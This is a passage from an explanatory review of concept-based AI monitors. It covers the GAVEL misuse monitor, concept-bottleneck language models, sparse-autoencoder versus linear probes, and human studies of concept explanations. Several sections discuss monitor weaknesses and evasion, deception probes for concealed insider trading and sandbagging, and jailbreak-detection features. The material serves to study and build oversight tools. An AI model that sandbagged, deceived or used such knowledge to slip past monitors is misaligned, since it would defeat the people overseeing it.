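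Shorter lists leave less room for mistakes, which explains part of the improvement. With lists of equal length, ReCAP was still more reliable on blood cells, so it also chose better concepts there. Some of the improvement also comes from a final step that deletes findings whose removal barely changes the result. On skin images, this step raised the share of explanations without a wrong finding from 65% to 81%. The deleted findings had still influenced which questions ReCAP asked next, so the shortened list does not fully record how it reached the diagnosis.

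Nahiduzzaman and colleagues conclude that uncertainty alone is a poor proxy for concept error. Two earlier methods that avoid uncertain concepts gave explanations with no wrong findings in 64% and 58% of cases, compared with 65% for an older method that ignores uncertainty. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two uncertainty-aware methods also choose their questions with a trained network, which adds errors. A method that uses such a network but ignores uncertainty reached only 50%, so accounting for uncertainty probably did help.

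The predictor's error rates support the same interpretation. The table compares the rates for all its answers with those for answers it gave when its uncertainty was below the threshold.

| Images | Wrong, all answers | Wrong, confident answers | Share of answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 18.3% | 11.0% | 70.4% |
| Breast ultrasound | 23.3% | 9.6% | 59.6% |
| Skin | 20.6% | 13.7% | 84.4% |
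| Knee X-rays | 6.8% | 2.4% | 79.8% |
| Blood cells | 8.2% | 2.7% | 75.9% |

Filtering out uncertain answers cut the error rate by between a third and two-thirds, but left up to 40% of the questions unanswered. On skin images, nearly one in seven confident answers was still wrong. If such errors were independent, a list of four confident findings would contain at least one false finding 45% of the time. A monitor that refers cases to a doctor only when its concept predictions are uncertain would not refer any of these.

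## Monitoring language models with named concepts

The same design carries over from images to text, with concepts such as "making a threat" or "payment tools". A language model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words) and computes new activations at each one. A monitor can score every concept at every token, so it can show which words triggered an alarm. Conversations add a difficulty because misuse often shows only in a combination of messages. Mentioning tax is harmless, but a chatbot that mentions tax and also threatens people with arrest is probably running a scam.

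*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built around such combinations. The monitor scores 23 concepts from a language model's activations and raises an alarm when the scores satisfy a written rule.

### How GAVEL scores concepts

The concepts are seven instructions to the user (such as "click" or "send"), three tasks (such as "create content"), six behaviours (such as "threaten" or "masquerade as human") and seven topics (such as "taxation"). GAVEL gets from these names to an alarm in five steps:

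1. GPT-4.1 writes about 300 short example texts for each concept. One example for "threaten" is "You will regret this unless you pay me."
2. The monitored model receives each text with an instruction to think about the concept while revising it. GAVEL records the activations at each token of the revision.
3. A small recurrent network, which processes tokens in order, learns to predict the concepts from these activations. It gives each concept its own probability, so several can be present at once.
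4. During a conversation, GAVEL maintains a presence vector with one entry per concept. The entry *s*<sub>t</sub>[*c*] is 1 if concept *c* has passed its threshold at any of the last *N* tokens, and 0 otherwise.
5. Rules built from "and", "or" and "not" turn the presence vector into an alarm.

Including the instruction in the second step made the concept classifier more accurate than feeding in the example texts alone. GAVEL uses activations from the attention mechanism, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. With these, the monitor caught 95.5% of misuse conversations on average, compared with 82.3% using activations from the other main part of each layer. The false alarm rate on harmless data was also lower, at 1.0% compared with 20.4%.

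The rules receive only zeros and ones, and people write them rather than train them, so no predictor can learn to exploit information hidden in a score. This removes the main way concept leakage can affect an alarm. A concept score can still respond to the wrong thing. Every training token follows an explicit instruction to think about one concept, while real conversations contain no such instruction and often involve several concepts. The classifier seems to handle several concepts at once, since 54% of the misuse dialogues that GAVEL detected had tokens with more than one active concept.

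### One rule traced through a conversation

The published rule for tax scams requires both the concept "threaten" and the concept "taxation". In an invented example, a scammer uses a chatbot to pose as a tax office. A concept counts as present here if its probability is at least 0.5. The table gives each concept's highest probability within each message.

| Content of the chatbot's message | Taxation | Threaten | Presence vector | Result |
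|---|---|---|---|---|
| A notice of an unpaid tax bill | 0.93 | 0.08 | (1, 0) | No alarm |
| A request for the person's address | 0.21 | 0.05 | (1, 0) | No alarm |
| A warning of arrest unless the money arrives today | 0.34 | 0.91 | (1, 1) | Alarm |

The concept "taxation" has been present since the first message, so the monitor raises an alarm when "threaten" appears in the third. A reviewer can go straight to the words about arrest.

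GAVEL can also give a graded score for rules that join *k* concepts with "and". It is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

*S* = (*P*(*c*<sub>1</sub>) × … × *P*(*c*<sub>k</sub>))<sup>1/k</sup>.

The score uses the highest probabilities so far. After the first message it is √(0.93 × 0.08) = 0.27, because one missing concept is enough to keep it low, and after the third it is √(0.93 × 0.91) = 0.92.

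A genuine tax assistant might set off the same alarm by explaining that late filing carries a 5% penalty, because GAVEL's definition of "threaten" mentions legal and tax consequences. The reviewer would see "threaten" attached to a factual sentence about a penalty and could dismiss the alarm. An engineer would also know which concept needs better examples.

In the published experiments, the window usually covered the whole conversation, so unrelated remarks could together trigger a rule. Suppose the classifier wrongly detects each of two concepts in 0.1% of five-token segments, independently. In a conversation of 400 segments, each concept has a 33% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>400</sup>) of being wrongly detected at least once, so a rule that requires both would give a false alarm in 11% of such conversations. Requiring the two detections to fall within 50 segments of each other would cut that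 to under 4%, but the rule could then miss a scam that develops slowly.

### Detection and false alarms

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse: phishing, attacks on databases, encouragement of delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, racism, election propaganda, and tax, romance and online-shopping scams. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects, and GPT-5 checked them. The researchers set aside 50 of the 150 misuse conversations for choosing thresholds.

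The main comparison used Mistral-7B, a small open model. The table gives averages over the nine kinds of misuse. The activation classifier is a black box that uses the same type of activations as GAVEL but predicts the kind of misuse directly. The last three monitors are moderation tools that judge the text.

| Monitor | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 96% | under 1% |
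| Activation classifier | 0.97 | 92% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 0.87 | 93% | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.69 | 69% | 0% |
| Perspective (Google) | 0.53 | 55% | 2% |

The moderation tools' averages partly reflect what their makers built them to find. OpenAI's tool was almost perfect on racism and anti-LGBTQ content but no better than guessing on scams, delusions and elections. One of the Llama Guard figures for delusions must be wrong if they all come from the same scores. A balanced accuracy of 86% with a 1% false alarm rate implies an AUROC of at least 0.72, but the published value is 0.62.

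Comparing GAVEL with the activation classifier is the fairest test of what named concepts add. Most of the activation classifier's false alarms were on harmless conversations related to phishing (35%) and elections (12%). It had learned from 9,000 misuse conversations and no harmless ones, so its training didn't teach it to tell phishing from ordinary talk about emails. GAVEL's classifier didn't train on harmless conversations either, but the people who wrote its rules could use their own knowledge of the difference. A company that runs a chatbot usually has plenty of harmless conversations, and a black box trained on them might perform as well as GAVEL.

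GAVEL instead raised more false alarms than the activation classifier on existing collections of harmless conversations. It wrongly flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot dialogues, while the classifier flagged 3%. On DialogueSum, a collection of everyday dialogues, the rates were 0.8% for GAVEL and 0% for the classifier. If one conversation in 1,000 were misuse, and GAVEL caught 94% of misuse and wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless conversations, only about one in 95 of its alarms would be correct.

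GAVEL's false-alarm rates also vary between the paper's experiments. For online-shopping scams, they are 0%, 4% and 14% in three comparisons, so the low average in the table is less certain than it looks.

GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, did about as well as GAVEL when it read and judged the conversations itself. Without GAVEL's rule definitions, it caught 92% of the misuse with almost no false alarms. With the definitions, it caught 94%, about the same as GAVEL in that comparison, but wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless election conversations.

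The election rule combines two concepts, "create content" and "electoral politics", so it covers a neutral article about an election as well as propaganda. Yet GAVEL applied the rule with a false alarm rate of 1%. GPT-4 may have misjudged the conversations, or GAVEL's concept scores may respond to something narrower than their names suggest. Checking the scores against human labels would settle which explanation is right, but the main results only measure whether the rules identified the right conversations.

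GAVEL did better than GPT-4 at the subtler task of detecting when a chatbot secretly promoted a medical service while appearing to give neutral advice. GAVEL caught 73% of 250 such conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of 100 harmless ones. GPT-4 caught 24% and flagged no harmless ones. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so a new comparison could turn out differently.

The concepts also transferred across languages. Using example texts only in English, GAVEL caught 95% to 97% of misuse in Spanish and 86% to 98% in Mandarin, across four kinds of misuse.

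### The cost of adding a rule

If a rule's concepts are already on the list, adding the rule means writing one line, with no data collection or retraining. The medical-marketing rule needed new concepts such as "healthcare" and "promoting". For each new concept, someone has to supply example texts, run them through the monitored model and retrain the concept classifier.

Rozenfeld and colleagues automated much of this work with language models that write the rules, concepts and example texts from a description. They tested the automated version on samples from three existing safety benchmarks, where it caught 76% of phishing requests, 97% of politically risky texts, 91% of racist texts and 98% of homophobic ones. They reported no false-alarm rates for these tests, so it's unclear whether the generated rules are precise enough to use.

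Monitoring a different model requires new activations and a new classifier, but the example texts and rules stay the same. Rozenfeld and colleagues reused them with three other open models, and the smaller or weaker ones sometimes gave noisier concept scores. Running GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds Mistral-7B takes per token, an increase of less than 1%.

### Concept bottlenecks inside a language model

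GAVEL monitors a finished model from outside. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) instead rebuilt language models so that their output depends on a layer of named concepts.

The first version classifies texts. ChatGPT writes between 208 and 476 concepts for each task, and a separate model scores how well each training text matches each concept. The language model learns to reproduce those scores, and a linear layer predicts the text's class from them. On four datasets (two of reviews, one of news articles and one of encyclopedia entries), the classifier's accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of a black-box model's.

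Part of that accuracy comes from a step that probably causes concept leakage. ChatGPT writes the concepts separately for each class, and the method sets a concept's training score to zero whenever the text belongs to a different class. If "overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, a positive review that complains about the price scores zero for "overpriced". The step raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, but it trains the model to give concept scores that reflect the verdict as well as the text.

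The second version generates text. No list of concepts covers everything a chatbot might write, so Sun and colleagues added a residual layer. During training, a small classifier tries to predict the concepts from this layer, and the layer learns to make those predictions uninformative, which makes it harder for the model to bypass the named concepts. When they raised one concept's value, the model wrote the intended kind of text 76% to 95% of the time, compared with 21% to 69% without this training.

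Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with four concepts: harmless request, harmful request, harmless reply and toxic reply. It detected harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, and setting the reply concepts produced the intended kind of reply 91% of the time. They published no results for a black-box model on this task, so we can't tell whether the concept layer helped or hurt detection.

The explanation is also limited, because "harmful request" only restates the monitor's verdict. An alarm based on it gives no more reason than a black-box score does. The chatbot can highlight the words that raised the score, which helps a reviewer find the relevant passage. A list with separate concepts for threats, weapons or personal data would explain more but might be less accurate.

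### Sparse-autoencoder features against ordinary probes

A builder can make a detector from a few sparse-autoencoder features instead of writing a vocabulary. If each feature stands for one clear property, the detector might rely less on accidental patterns in its training data. Several studies compared such detectors with ordinary probes, which use all the activations at once.

In a 2025 report, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well the two detect harmful intent in requests. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. Some of the test requests hid a harmful purpose, and others contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as synonyms for key words in that text.

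The ordinary linear probe performed best, with an AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. No single sparse feature could separate even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features did nearly as well as the probe on familiar data but worse on unfamiliar data, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

One reason is that the autoencoder discards useful information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations rebuilt by the autoencoder, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. Further training the autoencoder on chatbot conversations reduced the drop on unfamiliar data only to 0.039.

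The features did help clean up the data. One of those that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and it worked only because the harmless collection alone contained questions. Someone looking only at the ordinary probe's accuracy might have missed this problem. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the probe too.

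The result for deception is similar. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes a comparison by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on a 70-billion-parameter model. Logistic regression on the model's ordinary activations detected deceptive answers better than the other probes tested, including one built on sparse features.

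A practical test of personal-data detection had the opposite result. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agent of Rakuten, a Japanese company. To protect customers, the builders trained the system only on synthetic messages, then tested it on real ones. Detectors built on sparse features lost less recall on real messages than those built on ordinary activations, and Rakuten deployed a sparse-feature detector.

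Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, also tested a smaller language model fine-tuned for this task. The model matched the sparse-feature detector at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it at finding at least half of each item. The sparse features gave no advantage when the data were only in English. The published results don't include the features' names. The detector combines the features with a random forest, a large set of decision trees, so it doesn't produce a short list of reasons.

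The detector had an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when the same language model was asked to find the personal data. It was also 10 to 500 times cheaper than larger models with comparable accuracy. These savings come from using activations, so an ordinary probe offers them too.

Personal data may suit sparse features better than harmful intent does, because a phone number occupies a few tokens and looks similar everywhere, while harmful intent depends on the meaning of a whole request. Goodfire also suggests other reasons, including the larger change from synthetic to real data, the Japanese text and a smaller autoencoder.

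The comparison also depends on how a detector combines tokens. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), one apparent advantage of sparse features shrank when the ordinary probe could also learn which tokens to weight most. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) covered a broad range of classification tasks beyond safety. Sparse features did better on some data sets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain.

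Results for narrower tasks are mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compared sparse features with linear probes at detecting whether a question could be answered. The best single features were right about 80% of the time on familiar data, against 90% for the probes, and results on unfamiliar data varied widely. Sparse features did better in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), where a detector restricted to features involved in refusing requests gave a clearer signal on disguised harmful instructions than a probe on all activations.

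### Using descriptions to choose what a probe learns

Human-readable descriptions can improve a detector even when the detector doesn't output them. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-play scenarios in which a language model had a reason to lie, then tested them on other kinds of deception. An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

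Yoo and Skapars divided the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the training examples varied most. For each component, they gave a language model the examples at both extremes and had it describe the difference and rate how well that difference would apply to other situations. They kept the 19 components with the highest ratings and trained a new probe on those alone.

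The AUROC rose to 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging. Choosing the components using labelled examples of the new kinds of deception raised it to 0.929 and 0.832, so the descriptions captured much of the possible gain on insider trading and a quarter of it on sandbagging. The evidence comes from one model and one training set.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* had less success with a related approach. Removing features whose descriptions suggested an accidental pattern recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost on unfamiliar data. Most of the failing features seem to have been relevant but unreliable on the new data, and a reader can't tell that from a description.

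### What written rules add and what they cost

A written rule lets engineers inspect and change the monitor's policy. GAVEL's phishing rule requires "create content" together with at least one of "click", "provide" or "personal information". A party invitation that asks guests to click a link also meets these conditions. Rules this broad may explain some of GAVEL's false alarms on UltraChat, which contains many requests for help with writing. An engineer who spots the problem can add a condition, such as "masquerade as human", and recheck logged presence vectors within seconds. With a black-box classifier, the same change would usually require new training examples.

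Each condition added to a rule also creates another chance to miss a case. If a monitor detects each concept in 95% of the conversations that contain it, and the misses are independent, a rule that needs two concepts catches 90% of cases and a rule that needs three catches 86%. Adding alternatives joined by "or" recovers some of the missed cases but causes more false alarms.

Rules also set the limits of what counts as misuse. GAVEL's racism rule requires "create content" and ethnic identity, plus either threats or hate speech. If a chatbot insulted a user's ethnicity in conversation without writing an article or post, the rule, read literally, would not flag it. Anyone who thinks of this case can find the gap by reading the rule.

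The monitor misses misuse that none of its listed concepts describe, and people who know the rules may find ways around them. Rozenfeld and colleagues hope that organisations will share concepts and rules, as security teams share rules for detecting computer attacks. Sharing would spread the work, but each organisation would still have to check the concept scores on its own model and conversations.

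Some systems take their vocabulary from sparse features instead. *ConceptGuard* (2025) applies logical rules to named features associated with attempts to get around a model's safety training. It outperformed models that relied on safety training alone, but it used activations from only the first block of the network. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a simpler detector that uses features active much more often on toxic text than on clean text. The features need no names, and an engineer can trace every alarm to a feature, a layer and a token. A reviewer would still have to work out what the feature responds to in order to judge whether the alarm was justified.

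## Whether people can use concept-level alarms

Naming the concepts behind an alarm is useful only if it helps people act better. A driver might anticipate what a car will do, an expert might correct a wrong score, and an auditor might check whether a system meets its written safety requirements. Most studies of these uses, like those in medical imaging, test models that make decisions themselves rather than monitors.

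### Anticipating what a car will do

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) put named concepts into the planner of a real self-driving car, an experimental vehicle from Motional. The original planner generates 146 possible paths. For each path *i*, it computes a vector *z*<sub>i</sub> from the path and the scene, and a final layer turns the vector into a score for how closely the path resembles human driving. The car follows the path with the highest score.

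The concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net, replaces the final layer with two small networks:

*r*<sub>i</sub> = *R*(*C*(*z*<sub>i</sub>)).

The network *C* scores eight or ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and *R* computes the path's score *r*<sub>i</sub> from those scores alone. Kenny and colleagues trained *C* on labelled driving scenes and *R* to choose the same paths as the original planner. They left the rest of the planner unchanged. In simulation, the driving results of the two planners differed by less than 1%.

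Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because *R* receives only the concept scores. This shows that the scores affect the car's choice, but not that they measure the concepts they are named after. On held-out data, the concepts' average F1 was 0.31, and only a fifth of the "approaching stopped vehicle" detections were correct. Yet *R* chose the original planner's path about 95% of the time. Scores this inaccurate could hardly identify one path among so many unless they also carried other information, so concept leakage is likely.

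The driver's display also shows concept scores only for the chosen path. If *R* were linear, a concept that scored equally high for all 146 paths would not affect the choice, even if the display showed it at 90%.

The team tested the car on a closed course and a private lot with an experienced safety driver, who could see the concept scores as percentages. The table describes three events.

| Event | Driver's first view | Concept display | Follow-up |
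|---|---|---|---|
| The car stopped near parked cars | It had reacted to a passenger pick-up zone | "Close to another vehicle" was high | The car moved off after the driver restarted it farther from the parked cars |
| The car stopped beside a traffic cone | It had reacted to the cone | "Approaching stopped vehicle" rose, with no vehicle there | The car stopped at the same place after the team removed the cone |
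| The car stopped for a cyclist | It handled cyclists safely | "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1% | The planner had no suitable input for cyclists, and a rule-based backup had stopped the car |

The cyclist test is the best evidence that the display changed what the driver did. The driver began switching on self-driving at lower speeds before the researchers discovered that the planner was choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist. In the event near the parked cars, the original planner was driving and the concept network only ran alongside it, so the claim of causal faithfulness doesn't apply there.

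Kenny and colleagues then showed videos of the events to 120 people online. One group saw the concept explanations, and the other read only that the car had learned from human demonstrations. On a scale from 1 to 7, both groups rated how much they agreed with the driver's initial, mistaken view. Average agreement was 3.37 with concept explanations and 5.46 without them.

The study doesn't measure anticipation, because participants did not have to predict what the car would do next. The ratings also can't be used to tell a true explanation from a convincing false one. In a fourth event, the car braked for no visible reason while "approaching stopped vehicle" was active. That explanation also turned participants against the driver's first view, although a fault in the path generator had caused the braking. The researchers left the event out of the results after finding the fault.

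### Deciding whether the model is right

A stricter test is whether concepts help people make correct decisions. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two controlled experiments with 705 people in total. In one, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, a task similar to reviewing a monitor's alarms. In the other, participants sorted photographs of sparrows into two species.

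Each participant received one of four kinds of support: none, the model's answer alone, the answer with six concepts, or the answer with six concepts that the participant could edit. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird concepts included "striped chest". Everyone judged ten items, which the researchers chose so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two.

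The table gives the participants' accuracy. The first three figures in the last column are calculated from the published averages and could be off by about five points.

| Support | Emails | Birds | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
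| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

In both experiments, people did better with concepts than with no support. But they did not do significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer, so most of the benefit may have come from the answer.

The items that the model got wrong matter most for safety, because they show whether people can notice a mistake. For emails, fixed concepts raised accuracy on these items from 55% to 68%, which was only just statistically significant. For birds, people seem to have done best on these items without any support. None of the differences in the last column was significant, but the pattern is consistent with over-reliance on the model.

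About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, accuracy on birds with editable concepts rose to 86%, compared with 79% for the answer alone, a difference that was just statistically significant. This comparison is weaker than the main one because people who choose to edit may also be more careful. The researchers think motivation is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since excluding people who never edited made no difference for emails. However, careful inspection may help more with birds, where the concepts are visible features.

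Editing didn't increase overall trust in the model in either experiment. People who edited were less likely than those who saw only the answer to say the model could outperform a novice. This could be an advantage for a safety monitor, since it may mean they had noticed the model's mistakes.

### Over-trust and differences between studies

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found clearer signs of over-trust. Dermatology experts who didn't edit concepts agreed with the model in 81% of cases, but it was right in only 70%, so they must have agreed with wrong answers in at least 11% of cases. Experts who edited concepts agreed with the model in 66% of cases and were more accurate.

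The same work included a study in which lay people played a Blackjack task. Editing concepts made them agree with the model more often, whether they had an accurate or an inaccurate version of it, but raised their accuracy only with the inaccurate version. Seeing concepts without editing them raised both agreement and accuracy.

These results are less secure than those from the larger experiments. Bogani and colleagues point out that the lay study had only 13 people per condition and used sliders for concepts that are either true or false. The expert study had no group that saw only the model's answer, so it can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of the answer. Bogani and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Das and colleagues in which concept explanations improved people's performance in two games. That study measured how well people played afterwards without help,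 so it concerns teaching more than decision support.

Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. A video of a car braking doesn't show what the planner detected, so a concept display supplies information that people can't get from the video. Someone judging an email or a photograph can examine it directly, so the concepts only point to things already in it. The concepts also need to be easy to check. People can look for stripes on a bird, but may disagree about whether an email creates time pressure.

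The measures also differ. A persuasive explanation was enough to change the CW-Net ratings, whereas accuracy improves only if the person reaches the right answer. The CW-Net comparison group also received almost no information about the event, which makes a benefit easier to show than when the comparison group sees the model's answer.

The number of concepts may matter too. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) describes a study in which 125 people received explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or example images instead. Bogani and colleagues cite it as a sign that long lists may be impractical, so they used only six concepts. Results with six concepts may not carry over to a monitor that scores 112 attributes or 643 phrases.

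### Corrections from people who make mistakes

In the knee X-ray test described earlier, Koh and colleagues took the corrections from the data set, so nobody had to spot the wrong findings, and every correction was right by definition.

Real users are less reliable. In the email experiment of Bogani and colleagues, participants changed 22% of the wrong concept values and 9% of the right ones. In the bird experiment, they changed 33% and 5%. Because right values usually outnumber wrong ones, even a low rate of mistaken changes can introduce more errors than users correct. For example, if 6 of the 60 values a person saw were wrong, the bird rates would mean two corrections and about three new errors. Participants may have made some of the changes just to see how the answer would respond, and they could undo them.

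Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the model learn when to ask an expert about a concept. Besides "present" and "absent", each concept predictor has a third output, "defer", which passes the question to the expert. The model's own answer has a cost of 1 if it is wrong. Asking has a cost of λ, plus 1 if the expert is wrong. On average, asking is therefore worthwhile if

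λ + *e*<sub>expert</sub> < *e*<sub>model</sub>,

where the two *e* terms are the chances of error on that concept. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a bone spur and λ is 0.05. Asking an expert who is right 80% of the time costs 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, so the model should ask. With an expert who is right 60% of the time, the cost is 0.45, so the model should use its own answer.

These losses jump between 0 and 1, which makes them hard to minimise directly. Pugnana and colleagues therefore train with a smoother loss and prove that minimising it also minimises the original loss. The proof requires independent training and separate parameters for each concept predictor.

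They tested the method on artificial data with simulated experts of differing accuracy. In the table, querying an expert carries no penalty (λ = 0) except in the last row, where the penalty is so high that the model never queries one. The model always gives the final answer.

| Expert's accuracy on concepts | Concepts the model decides itself | Concept accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
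| 100% | 0% | 100% | 90.9% |
| 80% | 42% | 87.9% | 82.1% |
| 60% | 97% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Never asked | 100% | 83.9% | 82.6% |

A perfect expert raises final accuracy by about eight percentage points. An expert who is right 80% of the time raises concept accuracy by four points but doesn't improve final accuracy. The model almost never consults an expert who is right 60% of the time, so that expert does little harm. If an ordinary bottleneck let either of these imperfect experts set every concept, its concept accuracy would fall to 80% or 60% respectively, below the model's own 84%.

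The model kept much of the gain when it asked the expert less often. With a perfect expert and λ at 0.2, it decided half of the concepts itself and its final accuracy was 88.5%. Deciding the other half would still be a heavy workload for someone watching a continuous stream of cases.

The simulated experts were equally likely to be wrong on every case. Real experts find some cases harder than others, so the model could learn more about when to request an expert's answer. But it has to learn this from examples of that expert's answers, so a monitor with several operators may need examples from each of them.

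For bird photographs, Pugnana and colleagues simulated human answers based on how certain the original annotators had been. Asking about concepts gave no overall advantage on these photographs, although it helped in individual cases. For one photograph of a sparrow partly hidden by grass, the model selected five of the 112 concepts to ask about. Some of the simulated answers were wrong, but together they changed the model's answer to the right species.

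Experts can't make up for a missing concept by answering questions about the others. In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs, the concept list couldn't separate cats from deer. When questions carried no penalty, the model reached 90.7% accuracy if experts could answer only questions about concepts, and 98.4% if they could also give the final answer. A monitor would likewise need a way for the operator to report a hazard directly.

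These tests measured accuracy after the model had chosen its questions. Correction still has other risks. A few true corrections can make a residual model worse, and corrections may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

### Tracing requirements in a safety case

An auditor has more time than a driver and can examine thousands of cases before anyone uses the system. Car makers present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. It divides a broad goal into smaller claims until each one can be supported with evidence.

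Machine learning makes this difficult because a label such as "roadwork sign" doesn't specify what the network should look for. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) uses a concept bottleneck to make the requirement more specific for a traffic sign classifier. When the classifier recognises a roadwork sign on a motorway, the car hands control back to the driver, so a missed sign is dangerous.

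One branch of their argument starts from the requirement "Roadwork signs shall be detected" and divides it into measurable claims. The table shows this branch and the evidence each claim would need. The last claim is an assumption that the others depend on.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The classifier finds enough of the roadwork signs | Recall above a justified threshold, on images that cover the expected roads, weather and damage |
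| It finds the white background, red border, triangular shape and construction symbol | Recall for each concept, checked against what is visible in each image |
| Its answers follow from the right concepts | A count of correct answers that rest on wrong concepts |
| Each score responds to its own feature | Tests that cover or change one feature and record which scores change |

When the classifier gets a sign wrong, an engineer can use the concepts the branch detected to see where to look, whereas an ordinary network gives only the wrong label. In the best of 50 training runs, the bottleneck misclassified one roadwork sign as a "yield" sign. It had detected the white background, red border and triangle but not the construction symbol.

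The paper does not specify the thresholds, and choosing them takes care. If recall is 99% for each of the four concepts, the classifier could miss at least one on up to 4% of roadwork signs. Guaranteeing that it finds all four on at least 99% of signs would require 99.75% recall for each concept. Costa de Araujo and colleagues did not publish recall for these concepts.

For the claim that answers follow from the right concepts, they compared concepts and final answers on 12,630 test images:

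| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Final answer wrong | 0 | 285 |

The 57 answers that were correct despite a wrong concept would count as successes in an ordinary accuracy figure. In one of them, the model reported a red border on a sign that had none. An auditor could use such cases to find unreliable concepts before they cause a wrong answer.

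The table is weaker evidence that the model recognises the concepts separately. The researchers assigned concept labels by type of sign, without checking what was visible in each photograph, and each type has its own combination of concepts. As with the species-wide bird labels, a network could do just as well by recognising the whole sign and outputting the matching combination, even if no score responded to its named feature. Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that correlated concepts make it hard to tell whether a model has learned each one.

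The safety case also includes runtime rules, which would act as a simple concept monitor. They require each sign to have exactly one main colour and one shape, at most one border colour, and no more than three numbers and three symbols. The rules would flag one published error, in which the model detected neither a colour nor a shape on a priority-road sign and classified it as "no entry".

But the rules would not catch the missed roadwork sign, because without the construction symbol, the predicted concepts describe a valid yield sign. They would also miss a case where the model mistook an ice warning for a "keep right" sign, because the seven concepts it got wrong happened to form a plausible sign. Costa de Araujo and colleagues did not report how many of the 285 wrong answers the rules would flag or how many correct ones they would reject.

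Traceability came with a loss of accuracy. Averaged over the 50 runs, the bottleneck was right on 97.3% of images and the ordinary network on 99.1%. For roadwork signs, the bottleneck's recall was about two percentage points lower on average. The researchers had rounded the concept scores to 0 or 1 to prevent leakage, which probably explains part of the loss. Anyone making a safety case for the bottleneck would have to show that the more detailed evidence justifies missing more signs, or that a second system would catch the signs it misses.

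Traffic signs are also an unusually easy subject because their designers gave them standard colours, shapes and symbols. Costa de Araujo and colleagues expect pedestrians to be much harder to describe this way. They did not test the argument on safety assessors, so it is unknown whether concept-level evidence would help assessors find more faults or only make them more willing to approve the system.
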